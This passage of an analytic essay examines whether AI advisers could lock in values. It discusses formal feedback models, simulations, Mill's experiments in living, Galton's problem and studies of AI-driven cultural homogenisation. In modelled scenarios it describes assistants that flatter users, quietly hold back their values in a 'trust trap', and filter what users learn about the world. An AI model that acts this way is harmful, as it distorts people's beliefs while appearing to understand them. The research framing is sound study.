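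A sceptic can add that regimes have often claimed to be permanent and have always been wrong. This record is weaker evidence here, because the argument is that AI could remove the usual causes of failure. But unforeseen causes have also ended many regimes, which is a reason to ask for more than a description of how permanence might work.

The argument also concerns someone who deliberately uses AI to preserve a set of values. The lenient references spread without anyone intending it, and nobody enforces them. If they persisted, it would be because people trained the adviser on one another's letters, passed the norm to their children or found it too risky to be frank. Researchers can use formal models to examine whether such a loop would keep values in place without enforcement. The case for extremely long-lasting lock-in does not show that it would, though somebody might later decide to preserve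 a norm that spread by accident.

### When is it worth waiting?

Even a small risk of lock-in may be a reason to delay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined this kind of decision in 1974, using the development of wild land as their main case. A society that builds on a valley cannot get the wilderness back. If it expects to learn more about the valley's worth, it has a reason to wait even when building looks slightly better on average, because waiting lets it use what it learns. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

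Suppose a country is deciding whether to allow the adviser. The resulting change in values has a 60% chance of being good, worth +10 in each of two ten-year periods, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −12 in each. Life without the adviser counts as 0. The expected value of allowing it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2 per period.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
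| Adopt now, irreversibly | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Wait, and learn the answer elsewhere | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt now, reversibly | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Wait without learning anything | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The expected gain of 6 comes from acting on the answer to whether the change is good. There is a 60% chance that it is, in which case the country gains 10. Otherwise the country avoids or reverses the change and gets 0. Reversible adoption is the best choice because the country learns from its own experience and also gets the first period's average benefit.

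This result assumes that reversal causes no loss and that people recognise a bad outcome. If reversal causes a loss of k, the total for reversible adoption falls to 7.2 − 0.4k, because the country reverses only in the 40% of cases that turn out badly. Once k is above 3, waiting and learning elsewhere is better. When k reaches 12, the country loses as much by reversing as it would from another bad period, so the ability to reverse has no value.

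A shifted standard has a similar effect. If people recognise a bad result with probability r, and never mistake a good result for a bad one, reversible adoption is worth 2.4 + 4.8r. It beats waiting and learning elsewhere only if they recognise a bad result more than 75% of the time. If they never recognise one, it is worth 2.4, the same as irreversible adoption, even though they could have gone back.

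The value of waiting also depends on q, the chance of learning the answer elsewhere. Over two periods, waiting is worth 1.2 + 4.8q, which is better than irreversible adoption only when q is above a quarter. Over ten periods, waiting one period and learning the answer is worth 54, compared with 12 for irreversible adoption now. Learning the answer first is worth more the longer a mistake would last. But waiting one period without learning it is worth 10.8, which is 1.2 less than adopting at once.

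The numbers are invented, and a less favourable set would change the ranking. If the average value of adoption were negative, for instance, the country should stay out until new evidence favoured adoption. The calculation also leaves out the risks of inaction other than the lost benefit, and it measures every outcome by one fixed standard, which may not be possible when values themselves change. Still, when adoption looks good on average, delay helps only if the country can gain evidence while it waits. A country that held back while its neighbour used the adviser might find out whether lenient references did harm. If every country held back and nobody ran trials, they would all face the same decision ten years later with no more evidence.

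## What do models of human-AI feedback say about lock-in?

Formal models of the feedback loop can show whether ordinary use of the adviser would be enough to keep the lenient norm in place. The population stays wrong forever in some models and recovers in others, though sometimes very slowly. This difference matters for experimentalism, which relies on correcting mistakes and can work when correction is slow but not when it never happens.

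### Counting the same evidence again and again

Suppose 100 managers want to know how much a careless employee costs a new employer. Each sees a few cases a month, which are noisy but unbiased, so a manager who averaged her own cases would eventually get the right answer. But every manager also asks an AI adviser, whose estimate comes largely from what the managers believe. Each manager treats its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects beliefs that managers took from the adviser the month before.

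Qiu and colleagues turn this mistake into a Bayesian model. Each belief has a mean and a precision, which measures the believer's confidence. A person's private estimate is the average of their own observations, and its precision grows by the same amount every round. The person combines this estimate with the AI's latest one to form an aggregate belief. They weight each estimate by its precision, after multiplying the AI's precision by a trust value, λ₂. A λ₂ of 1 leaves the AI's precision unchanged, and a λ₂ of 0 means the person ignores the AI. People don't talk to one another, but the AI combines its own information with everyone's aggregate beliefs in the same way, multiplying each person's precision by λ₁.

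To see what happens, follow one piece of evidence around the loop. The AI passes it to each person, who gives it λ₂ times its original weight. If there are N agents in total, one AI and N − 1 people, then N − 1 people pass it back, and the AI multiplies each of their reports by λ₁. The AI's own evidence returns to it with (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times the weight it had before. If this factor is below 1, the echo dies away and people's beliefs approach the truth. The population locks in to a false belief, with probability 1, if

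(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Above the threshold, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate. People therefore become increasingly confident, and later observations have little effect on their beliefs.

In Qiu and colleagues' example of N = 101, lock-in requires only that both trust values exceed 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the factor is 1, and by their result the population still reaches the truth. At 0.11 the factor is 1.21, and the observations from the first ten rounds keep about 61% of the weight in everyone's belief, however many rounds follow. Equal weighting would give them 1% after 1,000 rounds. A few unlucky cases in the first months could therefore settle what managers believe about careless employees.

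The main text states the theorem for the private estimate μ̂. This must be a slip, since an average of independent, unbiased observations always approaches the truth. The proof in the appendix defines the error by the aggregate belief ν̂, for which the theorem makes sense. Under this correction, each manager in a locked-in population still has the right answer in her own records, but she overrules them because the adviser seems much more certain. Researchers could therefore discover the population's mistake by asking managers only what they had seen for themselves.

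How easily real populations would cross the threshold depends on how trust changes as the number of users grows. With a million users and λ₂ at 0.5, λ₁ would only need to exceed two in a million. But if the developer treated all the users together as worth one observer, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues mention that people tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger, so a large population does not automatically meet the condition.

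The lock-in is also permanent only if the managers' trust lasts. Suppose that after 100 rounds with both values at 0.11, a scandal lowers their trust to 0.07. The factor falls to 0.77, and the echo that built up over the 100 rounds shrinks back to its original size in a little over 70 more rounds. New observations can then correct the belief. But managers in the model have no particular reason to become suspicious, because the adviser agrees with them.

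Everyone in this model would eventually find the truth without AI, so the AI can't improve the final result. It can only help people get there faster or mislead them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its AI also feeds a population's beliefs back to that population, but the test is whether the AI brings the long-run consensus closer to what people would believe if they pooled all their private information. People who learn only from one another may not reach that belief either, so an AI could help.

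### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate both 100 people and the authority those people consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

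In each round, the authority read the agents' beliefs and reported one of its own, and the agents then updated theirs. A larger model scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group converged at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps with an average close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9.

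The instructions probably account for some of the convergence. The authority had to choose whichever existing belief best represented its own view, in fewer than ten words. The agents were told that the authority had expertise, and they had to take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. Such rules make it hard for a group to settle on a compromise. Showing how much of the convergence came from the loop itself would require runs with looser instructions.

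The agents also received no new evidence, so they never had a good reason to revise their beliefs. The simulation can therefore show only that opinions converge, not that they are locked in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and want later simulations to give agents evidence as well as an authority. As it stands, the simulation adds little to what the theorem shows about permanence.

### An assistant with an old picture of its user

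A personal AI assistant could also hold values back by continuing to treat people as if they hadn't changed. Suppose a manager told her assistant years ago that she hated hurting anyone's feelings. She now thinks frankness is often kinder, but the assistant still drafts gentle letters and gives gentle reasons for them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has an assistant like this.

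Their model has three main quantities. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best under present conditions. The researchers' simulations use 60 dimensions, but a single number for each quantity is enough to show how the model works:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

In the first equation, the assistant draws the user towards its picture of her with strength α, while her own experience draws her towards E at the rate w. In the second, the assistant updates its picture at the rate λ, which is unrelated to the trust values in the other model. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the user, not how well its makers have aligned it.

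If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed, some way behind. To keep moving, the assistant has to trail the user by v/λ, so it holds her back with a force of αv/λ. Her own learning must overcome this and also keep her moving at v. Setting w times her lag equal to v + αv/λ gives

lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v.

The multiplier is how many steps out of date her values are. The table uses the researchers' default rates, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Its last two columns describe a different case, in which conditions change suddenly once and then stay constant.

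| Influence α | Steps out of date under steady change | Slowest time constant after one shock | Share of the gap left 120 steps after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 steps | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 46 steps | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 128 steps | 37% |

In the model, people lag behind changing conditions even without an assistant, but a highly influential one makes the lag six times as long. Users get little warning of this, because the distance between user and assistant is v/λ however much influence (α) the assistant has. An assistant that holds its user back badly therefore seems to understand her as well as one with hardly any influence. At the default speed of change, the researchers' formula for how often people use an assistant gives 99.8% in both cases. The researchers call this a trust trap, and an assistant that flatters its users would make it harder to notice.

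The result is more hopeful after a single shock, because the gap always closes. The rates at which it changes are the solutions of s² + (α + λ + w)s + λw = 0, and both are negative for any positive α, λ and w. The time constants also come from this equation. Each is roughly the time the slowest part of the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its size. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the gap also always closes in their full model with many users.

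This does not fit well with their description of the result as value lock-in. In one simulation they give a population an extreme shock and report that people whose assistants have an influence of 0.5 become trapped in a badly adapted state. That simulation stops 120 steps after the shock. In the two equations above, the population is recovering slowly, with more than a third of the gap left at 120 steps, 10% after about 290 and 1% after about 580. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a population above the threshold keeps its error for as long as trust stays high.

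Slow recovery can still be a serious problem, depending on how long a step is. If a step is a day, 128 steps take about four months, and few people would worry. If it is a month, they take nearly eleven years, long enough for many applicants to lose jobs they deserved. We cannot tell from the equations which length is closer to the truth.

### When recovery stops short

Small changes to the same model can make the error permanent, such as letting the assistant filter what people learn about the world. If a manager hears about the results of her references only through the assistant's summaries, part of what she takes for experience is the assistant's old picture of her. If φ is the share of her information that passes through this filter, her effective learning rate falls to w(1 − φ) and the assistant's effective influence rises to α + φw. With α at 0.1, she is 40 steps out of date if nothing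 is filtered, 90 if half is, and 490 if nine-tenths is. When φ reaches 1, she has no contact with actual conditions, and after a single shock she stays permanently where she was before it.

Another change concerns the environment itself. Laws and institutions partly follow what people already believe. Tomašev and colleagues add a rate κ at which the environment moves towards the population's average values. If outside forces such as new technology would move the environment at speed u, its actual speed becomes

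u / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

The assistant slows change in people, who in turn slow change in their institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. When κ equals w, the environment moves at half its outside speed if the assistant has no influence (α = 0), a third if α is 0.1, and a seventh if α is 0.5.

Double stagnation is also hard to measure. With α at 0.5 and an environment that ignores public opinion, people's values trail the environment by 120 times the outside speed. When the environment follows public opinion, the gap is only about 17 times that speed, because the environment has slowed down too. This second society falls further every year behind the course it would have taken, but anyone who judged the assistants by how well people fitted their institutions would think it was doing much better than the first.

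The same equations imply that such a society never fully adjusts to a single shock. Suppose a court suddenly makes employers liable for false references, so that frank letters become the better practice. Managers adjust slowly because their assistants still draft lenient ones, and after years of complaints the legislature weakens the rule. With κ equal to w, law and opinion settle halfway between the old practice and the new one if assistants have no influence, a third of the way to the new one if α is 0.1, and a seventh of the way if α is 0.5. The gap between people's values and their environment is then zero, so a test based on that gap would indicate complete recovery even though the standard has shifted.

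A developer can also make the displacement permanent by giving its assistants fixed values. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls the assistant's picture of the user towards a set of values C chosen by the developer. If that pull is as strong as λ and α is 0.1, the user settles halfway between E and C and stays there. If α is 0.5, she settles five-sixths of the way from E to C. This is fine if the developer chose well, and such values could protect people when the environment changes for the worse. But if the developer chose badly, the user's shift towards C does not fade over time.

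A society can also become trapped if it has two or more stable states and a large enough shock tips it from one to another. The equations above cannot represent this because they are linear, so doubling a shock exactly doubles its effect and there is no tipping threshold. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to general knowledge. If AI gives them answers and they make less effort as a result, this shared knowledge can shrink until the society is stuck in a poor equilibrium. More accurate AI can then leave people worse off. Kallel stresses that this outcome is not guaranteed, and that better ways of collecting checked human knowledge could prevent it.

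### A remedy that needs the answer

Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence, α, while its user is far from E and restoring it once she has caught up. In their simulation of a sudden shock, this frees users whom an assistant with constant influence would hold back. Lowering α alone is not enough, because the assistant keeps its old picture of the user and pulls her back when its influence returns. So they also raise λ while the gap is large, which brings the picture up to date.

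Both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, which an assistant can't calculate without knowing E. The researchers accept that in practice it would need proxy signals, but choosing a proxy is itself a value judgment. A company that used hiring success as its signal would reduce the assistant's influence on managers whose letters led to bad hires, but not on managers whose lies led to good ones. The country needs to experiment because people don't already know which norm about references is right. The model also assumes that people should follow any change in E. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this is wrong if the change erodes human rights, for example, and that an assistant that kept older values might then do some good.

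A simpler remedy that avoids this difficulty is for the assistant to update its picture of the user at a faster rate all the time, which requires knowing V but not E. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the lag from 120 steps to 40. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make a real system swing back and forth.

Learning more from users has the opposite effect in the model of Qiu and colleagues, where a higher λ₁ brings the population closer to lock-in. The personal assistant does harm by reflecting its user as she used to be, so a more current reflection does less harm. But the shared adviser does harm by presenting people's own opinions back to them as new evidence, and giving those opinions more weight makes this worse. A product that remembers individual users and also trains on all of them could have both problems, and reducing one might make the other worse.

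### A model built on Dewey's account

*Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) follows Dewey more closely, though its model contains no AI. It simulates a society whose members use technologies to meet their needs. The technologies cause moral problems, which people notice if they hold a relevant value or once the problem has become severe. They can respond by giving a value more importance, either temporarily or permanently, or by inventing a technology that fits their values better. Values that have not been needed to address a problem for some time fade away.

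Lock-in here means that a society keeps using a technology it considers morally unacceptable, so the lock-in is to a technology and not to a set of values. De Wildt and van de Poel expected it to result from changing values combined with little innovation, but 7,168 runs of the model with different settings did not confirm this. Many short lock-ins occurred where people innovated little and mostly changed their values temporarily, because the old problem returned as soon as the old values did. But several larger lock-ins occurred where people innovated a great deal and mostly changed their values permanently. The old technology had become unacceptable, and the society kept using it until somebody found a replacement that fitted the new values.

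Dewey's cycle of problem and response therefore does not guarantee a quick escape from lock-in, even when people see that something is wrong. The country with the adviser could decide that false references were indefensible and still depend on the software that writes them.

In their simulations, De Wildt and van de Poel also gave each society a "value memory" between 0 and 100. Below about 20, people discovered most moral problems only after they had become severe. With longer memories, people often discovered problems through values they already held, and the total severity of the problems was lower. A country that had forgotten why vouching falsely for someone was wrong might likewise notice the problem only after the damage was obvious. Even this may be too optimistic, because the model assumes that people will recognise any problem that gets bad enough, so it cannot represent a loss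 that nobody minds.

De Wildt and van de Poel did not compare their results with real societies. All members of their simulated society share one set of values, and the society always prefers an acceptable technology if one is available. This rules out the familiar kind of lock-in, in which people keep using something although a better alternative exists. The model does show that an account like Dewey's can produce lock-in without the extra assumption that people are stubborn or irrational.

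### What the modellers supply

Both models of human-AI feedback assume that there is a right answer. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people are estimating a true quantity, and in Tomašev and colleagues' model, they are trying to keep up with E. An experimentalist can accept this assumption up to a point, because Dewey treats value judgments as predictions. Experience can show whether lenient references lead to bad hires, but it may not be able to show whether honesty matters when nobody suffers from its absence. On that second question, the models can show at most that a population's final view depends on accidents of timing or on what its software stores, which would be a reason to trust the view less.

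Modellers also choose how much correction comes from outside the feedback loop. In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone keeps receiving unbiased observations indefinitely, but nobody asks where the adviser got its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues assume that experience always pulls people towards E at the same rate. In real societies, auditors, courts and journalists sometimes trace a claim to its source, but there are also long periods when nobody checks.

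*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues that suggest how much this could matter. They concern Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying, though easier than learning for oneself, may leave a population no better off on average, because copiers rely on other people to notice when the world has changed. Adding an AI system that tracked the population's average did not remove the paradox, but letting people override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed did. In the references example, an employer misled by a glowing letter would need another way to find out about the next applicant.

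Finally, nobody has estimated the main rates from real people. The default influence of 0.1, the learning rate of 0.05 and the trust values in the other model are convenient numbers. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough first estimate of w, if people's drift back to their earlier views stands in for the pull of experience. In one experiment, about 39% of the effect remained after a month, which implies a rate of roughly 0.9 per month. In another, about 15% remained after ten months, which implies roughly 0.2 per month. The rates may differ because the experiments used different AI systems, but effects may also fade quickly at first and slowly later, which a model with one constant rate would miss. The slow part would matter most for lock-in, and measuring it would require following people for years while they kept using the system.

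## Could a plurality of communities and AI systems supply comparison cases?

People would depend less on such models if they could look at countries that had made different choices. Suppose twenty countries are deciding whether and how to use AI advice for job references. In some, everyone uses the adviser and letters become glowing. In others, employers choose an assistant that won't deny an applicant's failings. A few countries do without AI advice. Ten years later, anyone can compare how well employers hire, how often people with a poor record get a second chance, and how many jobs go to managers' relatives.

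Pluralism is most attractive in this case because it would ease several difficulties. A whole country is large enough for the full effects of a norm to appear. People in the countries with frank references still hold the old values and can judge the lenient letters by them. If leniency turns out to be a mistake, the countries that adopted it can copy a working alternative. The mistake also does less harm because it affects only some of the twenty countries.

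### Experiments in living

Mill defended this kind of variety in *On Liberty* (1859). Because people are fallible, he wanted "different experiments of living", in which people find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* describes the problem he had in mind as heavy pressure to conform, which bred mediocrity. An adviser that drafts everyone's letters could make people alike without that pressure, since people might no longer think of writing a frank letter even if nobody disapproved of it.

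Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that comparing nations can't show what made one of them rich, yet he later recommended experiments in living. Such an experiment can have the more modest aim of showing that a practice is possible. If managers believe that no firm could survive frank references, one country where firms do survive them proves the managers wrong, however unusual that country is. Showing that frankness improved hiring there is harder.

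The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, finds an example in Mill's own life. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill became deeply depressed. The doctrine didn't explain his depression or help him out of it, and he recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry. On Anderson's reading, people test a conception of the good by living according to it and seeing whether it helps them understand themselves and get through such a crisis, and Bentham's did badly on this test.

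Mill's experiment had no control group, but its failure was painful enough for him to notice, and someone else had already developed an outlook he could turn to. Employers in a country with lenient references may feel no such distress, and if every other country uses the same adviser, they will have no other outlook to turn to.

Federalism is the usual political version of the idea. In a 1932 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. According to *The rationality of political experimentation* (2020), theorists from Mill to Robert Nozick have thought that citizens can learn what justice requires by trying different forms of political life.

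Such experiments are informative only if communities differ in how people live, not just in their official principles, and if their results are reasonably independent of one another. Outsiders must also be able to observe the results and be willing to change their minds because of them. These requirements are hard to meet even without AI, and a shared AI system makes independence much harder.

### Twenty countries and two models

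In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases, since peoples might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. If ten societies got a custom from one source, counting them as ten pieces of evidence overstates the evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

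AI can recreate the problem among countries that have never copied each other's customs. Suppose ten of the twenty countries use assistants built on one base model and the other ten use assistants built on another. If one base model tends to excuse small lies, people in all ten of its countries are exposed to that tendency, even if their assistants have different names, languages and owners. This situation is known as algorithmic monoculture. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes research on it, including evidence that widespread reliance on one model can produce correlated errors.

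How many cases the twenty countries amount to depends on how closely results agree among countries that share a model. If n countries are divided into groups of m that share a model, and the correlation within each group is ρ, they give about as much information about an average effect as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent countries. For twenty countries in two groups of ten, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 10.5 independent cases, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 3.6. If the correlation is 1, there are only two.

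Some comparisons still work when communities share a model. Two countries with the same assistant and different laws on false references could be a good pair for studying the laws. But researchers could not learn about the assistant's effects from this pair if it affects both countries equally. For that, they would have to compare one group of ten with the other, and the two groups may differ for many other reasons.

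Galton's problem is in one respect easier to handle with software, because a developer knows which base model its assistant uses, whereas hardly anyone recorded how marriage customs spread. If developers published this information, researchers could at least avoid counting ten assistants built on one model as ten independent cases. Different base models might still have learned from many of the same web pages, or from text that another model had written.

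### How separate groups converge

Tomašev and colleagues extend their model of assistants and users to groups whose circumstances call for different values. In one case, values at +1 serve one group best and values at −1 serve the other best. They prove that as people's influence on one another becomes very strong compared with what they learn from experience, both groups end up at 0, which suits neither. AI plays no part in this result, because once the system has settled, each assistant's picture of its user matches the user and the assistant no longer shifts the user's values.

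The groups keep some of their difference if their ties are weaker, but shared software can reduce it further. Suppose a developer gives every assistant fixed values at 0. Tomašev and colleagues show that the first group settles at w/(w + c + 2s), where w is the strength of experience, s is the strength of social influence, and c is the pull of the developer's values. The second group settles at the same distance below 0.

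| What connects the two groups | Where they settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 and −1 |
| A developer's values, with a pull as strong as experience | +1/2 and −1/2 |
| Social influence as strong as experience | +1/3 and −1/3 |
| Both | +1/4 and −1/4 |

In the second row, which matters most for pluralism, two communities with no contact lose half of their difference. Such communities can also converge if their assistants train on each other's output. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people with no social connection and found that assistants trained this way grew closer to each other and away from their own users. The model's equations imply that, at its default rates, the users would eventually settle at about +1/3 and −1/3 if the assistants learned almost entirely from each other.

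In another version of the model, people ignore anyone whose values are too far from their own, and distinct groups can survive. This protects the groups' independence, but people who ignore each other's values may also ignore each other's results. Pluralism therefore needs communities that are separate enough to stay different but still learn from one another's results. They might do this by exchanging records of outcomes, such as how many new employees each country's firms dismissed, while keeping their own AI assistants and customs.

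Learning from the comparison also eliminates it. If nineteen countries see that the twentieth has a better norm and adopt it, no country with a different norm remains for comparison when circumstances change.

### Does AI make cultures and writers more alike?

The models show how differences could disappear, but not whether they are disappearing. The most relevant experiments compare how people from different countries write with and without AI.

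Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts, including one about a favourite food, one about a festival, and an email requesting leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions often had a Western slant, such as pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival.

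The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where identical texts would score 1. A statistical classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. AI also brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing than it brought American writing to unaided Indian writing.

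These changes are noticeable, but the two groups remained easy to tell apart overall. The study also has a small Galton's problem, because its main significance test treats 6,960 pairs of texts from 118 people as independent. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

AI can also shift American writing away from its usual style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite requests. The table shows the average change in such markers of indirectness per 100 words, compared with the email each participant wrote alone.

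| Draft offered | Japanese participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Indirect | +0.23 | +4.90 |

Japanese participants had used more of these markers without AI. The table implies that the gap between the countries narrowed by about 3.2 markers when both groups received the direct draft and by about 4.7 when both received the indirect one. If each group had received only the draft that matched its own culture, the gap would have widened by about 0.8. So a shared assistant can reduce a cultural difference, while culturally matched assistants might preserve it or even make people in the two countries appear to differ more than they would without AI.

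Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for their strong contrast, which probably made the effects larger than they would be in an ordinary office. The drafts also made up most of participants' final emails, with averages above 85%, so much of the change was in the software's words. Neither experiment tested whether people wrote differently afterwards without help, or whether their values had changed. Unaided emails still showed a national difference, so years of widely available AI had not made the two styles the same.

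Studies of creative work measure the variety within a population. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each task in each of several arrangements, from working alone to copying the AI's answer. When the task was to explain why stars might be vanishing from the sky, one person proposed that an artist was erasing an illusion, and another that aliens were draining the stars' energy. The AI's three sample answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Wider AI use generally improved the average quality of answers but reduced their diversity, most sharply when people copied the AI. Using more varied models reduced this loss of diversity, as did closer interaction between person and AI.

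Their measure of diversity is the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If a share x of people use AI, it equals

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B,

where H is the average difference between two unaided answers, A between two AI-assisted answers, and B between one of each. Suppose that H is 1, A is 0.5 and B is 0.9. When the first tenth of the population adopts AI, diversity falls only from 1 to 0.98, but when the last tenth does, it falls from 0.58 to 0.50. In this invented case, early monitoring would give little warning, and a small group that went without AI would preserve a disproportionate amount of variety.

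The size of the loss of variety differs widely between studies. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of toy ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. But *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 results from 19 studies, which found only a small homogenising effect. The effect was stronger in tightly constrained tasks than in open-ended ones. *AI and jobs* also mentions research in which simple automated agents helped groups of people make more creative connections. AI therefore doesn't always reduce variety, although it often does when many people take their ideas from the same system.

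### Varied answers and separate communities

Developers could try to preserve differences by building them into AI systems, an approach known as pluralistic alignment. They may need to, since Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of various AI models. They also describe three methods distinguished by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues: presenting several reasonable answers, letting someone steer the system towards a particular outlook, and matching the distribution of opinion in a population.

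An adviser that presented several answers might offer every manager a frank letter, a glowing one, and one that omits the employee's failings. This could help managers think and might keep the old norm from being forgotten. But everyone would get the same options, so they wouldn't lead any group to live differently from another.

Matching opinion has a similar limitation. If 60% of a country favoured frank references, the adviser might recommend frankness 60% of the time. Researchers could then compare outcomes for applicants whose managers received different advice by chance. This comparison would show the effect of one letter in a country with mixed norms, but not what life is like where nearly everyone is frank. The mixture of models that Nguyen and colleagues tested also produces variety within a population without creating communities that follow different norms.

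Personalisation gives each manager an assistant that follows her own values. Even a million different assistants may not supply a comparison case, because the managers hire from one another and read one another's letters.

Steerable assistants are more promising as a source of comparison cases if a community does the steering. One professional body could set its members' assistants to write frankly, and another could allow leniency. Each group would then be large enough for its norm's effects to show. If individuals could change the setting whenever frankness became inconvenient, the difference between the groups might not last. Even if the settings stayed fixed, both groups would still be exposed to anything in the base model that the settings didn't control.

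Separately governed models come closest to supplying comparison cases. Each community would choose its model's values, decide what the model learns from and control when it changes. Tomašev and colleagues mention an experiment in which Huang and colleagues used public deliberation to write a model's principles. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed as well as before on standard tests. This suggests that a public can help govern a model without making it less capable. But two communities' models would be independent only if they also had different sources of training data, which few communities could afford.

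### Why good experiments may not happen or may not help

Even truly independent communities might not learn much from one another. In *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, Barrett and Buchanan (2023) favour social experiments because these can reduce uncertainty about which goals are worth pursuing and how to achieve them. But they also identify four problems.

The *information problem* is that an experiment may not reveal anything relevant. For example, twenty countries might all use the same base model. Or employers in one country might hide their dismissals, making a bad norm look good from abroad.

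Barrett and Buchanan describe a *selection bias problem*: people may never carry out the experiments they would learn the most from. A country that keeps frank references provides useful evidence to the other nineteen, but its own applicants may lose jobs abroad to people with glowing letters, so its leaders have a reason to let another country be the exception. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a similar conflict among writers. AI ideas appeal to the average writer, and evolutionary models suggest that their use can spread even while it reduces the variety that groups need.

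The *uptake problem* arises when an experiment succeeds but nobody puts the results to good use. Employers who gain from vague letters may dismiss the evidence, and people with the new values may not see the other country's honesty as an advantage. Finally, the *risk problem* is that an experiment may put people in unacceptable danger, however much others could learn from it.

Barrett and Buchanan argue that injustice can make all four problems worse, and that in severe cases experimentation may set a society back. Suppose poor countries have to accept whatever assistant a foreign company offers, while rich countries wait for the results. The poor countries bear the risk, and if their workers have no effective way to complain, the rich countries may not even get accurate results.

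Their remedy is to repair or reduce the injustices that make experiments unreliable, and to expect less from experiments in the meantime. For AI, this might mean paying poorer communities to run their own systems, protecting people who report harm, and giving workers a say in the norms their employers adopt. This is demanding, since a society would have to know something about justice before it could rely on experiments to learn more. But people can often recognise that workers should be free to complain before they have settled what an ideal society would be like.

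### When an experiment goes badly

Adults who choose an unusual way of life accept some of its risks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a world of diverse communities that people could freely join and leave. But leaving may mean giving up a job, a language or a family, and it offers little escape if the other communities use the same AI system.

Children do not choose their community, and the experiment helps form the values they will later use to judge it. Nozick thought that children should learn about the alternatives, but he saw that some communities would want to keep that knowledge from them.

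The US Supreme Court faced a version of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade so that the community could preserve its way of life. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should also consider what the children wanted. Asking them is a sensible safeguard, though their answers will partly reflect the upbringing in question.

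Communities could reduce the unfairness by teaching children about other ways of life, letting outsiders inspect the results, and helping people who want to leave. Each measure also makes the community a little less independent. That seems acceptable when children are at risk, because their interest in a decent upbringing should outweigh other people's interest in a clean comparison.

Tolerating a community that wants to live in its own way is also different from preserving it so that others can learn from it. If one of the twenty countries found that its norm was harming its children and wanted to change, the other nineteen could not fairly ask it to keep the norm for the sake of the evidence.

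## Could sandboxes or a staged rollout restore the conditions of a trial?

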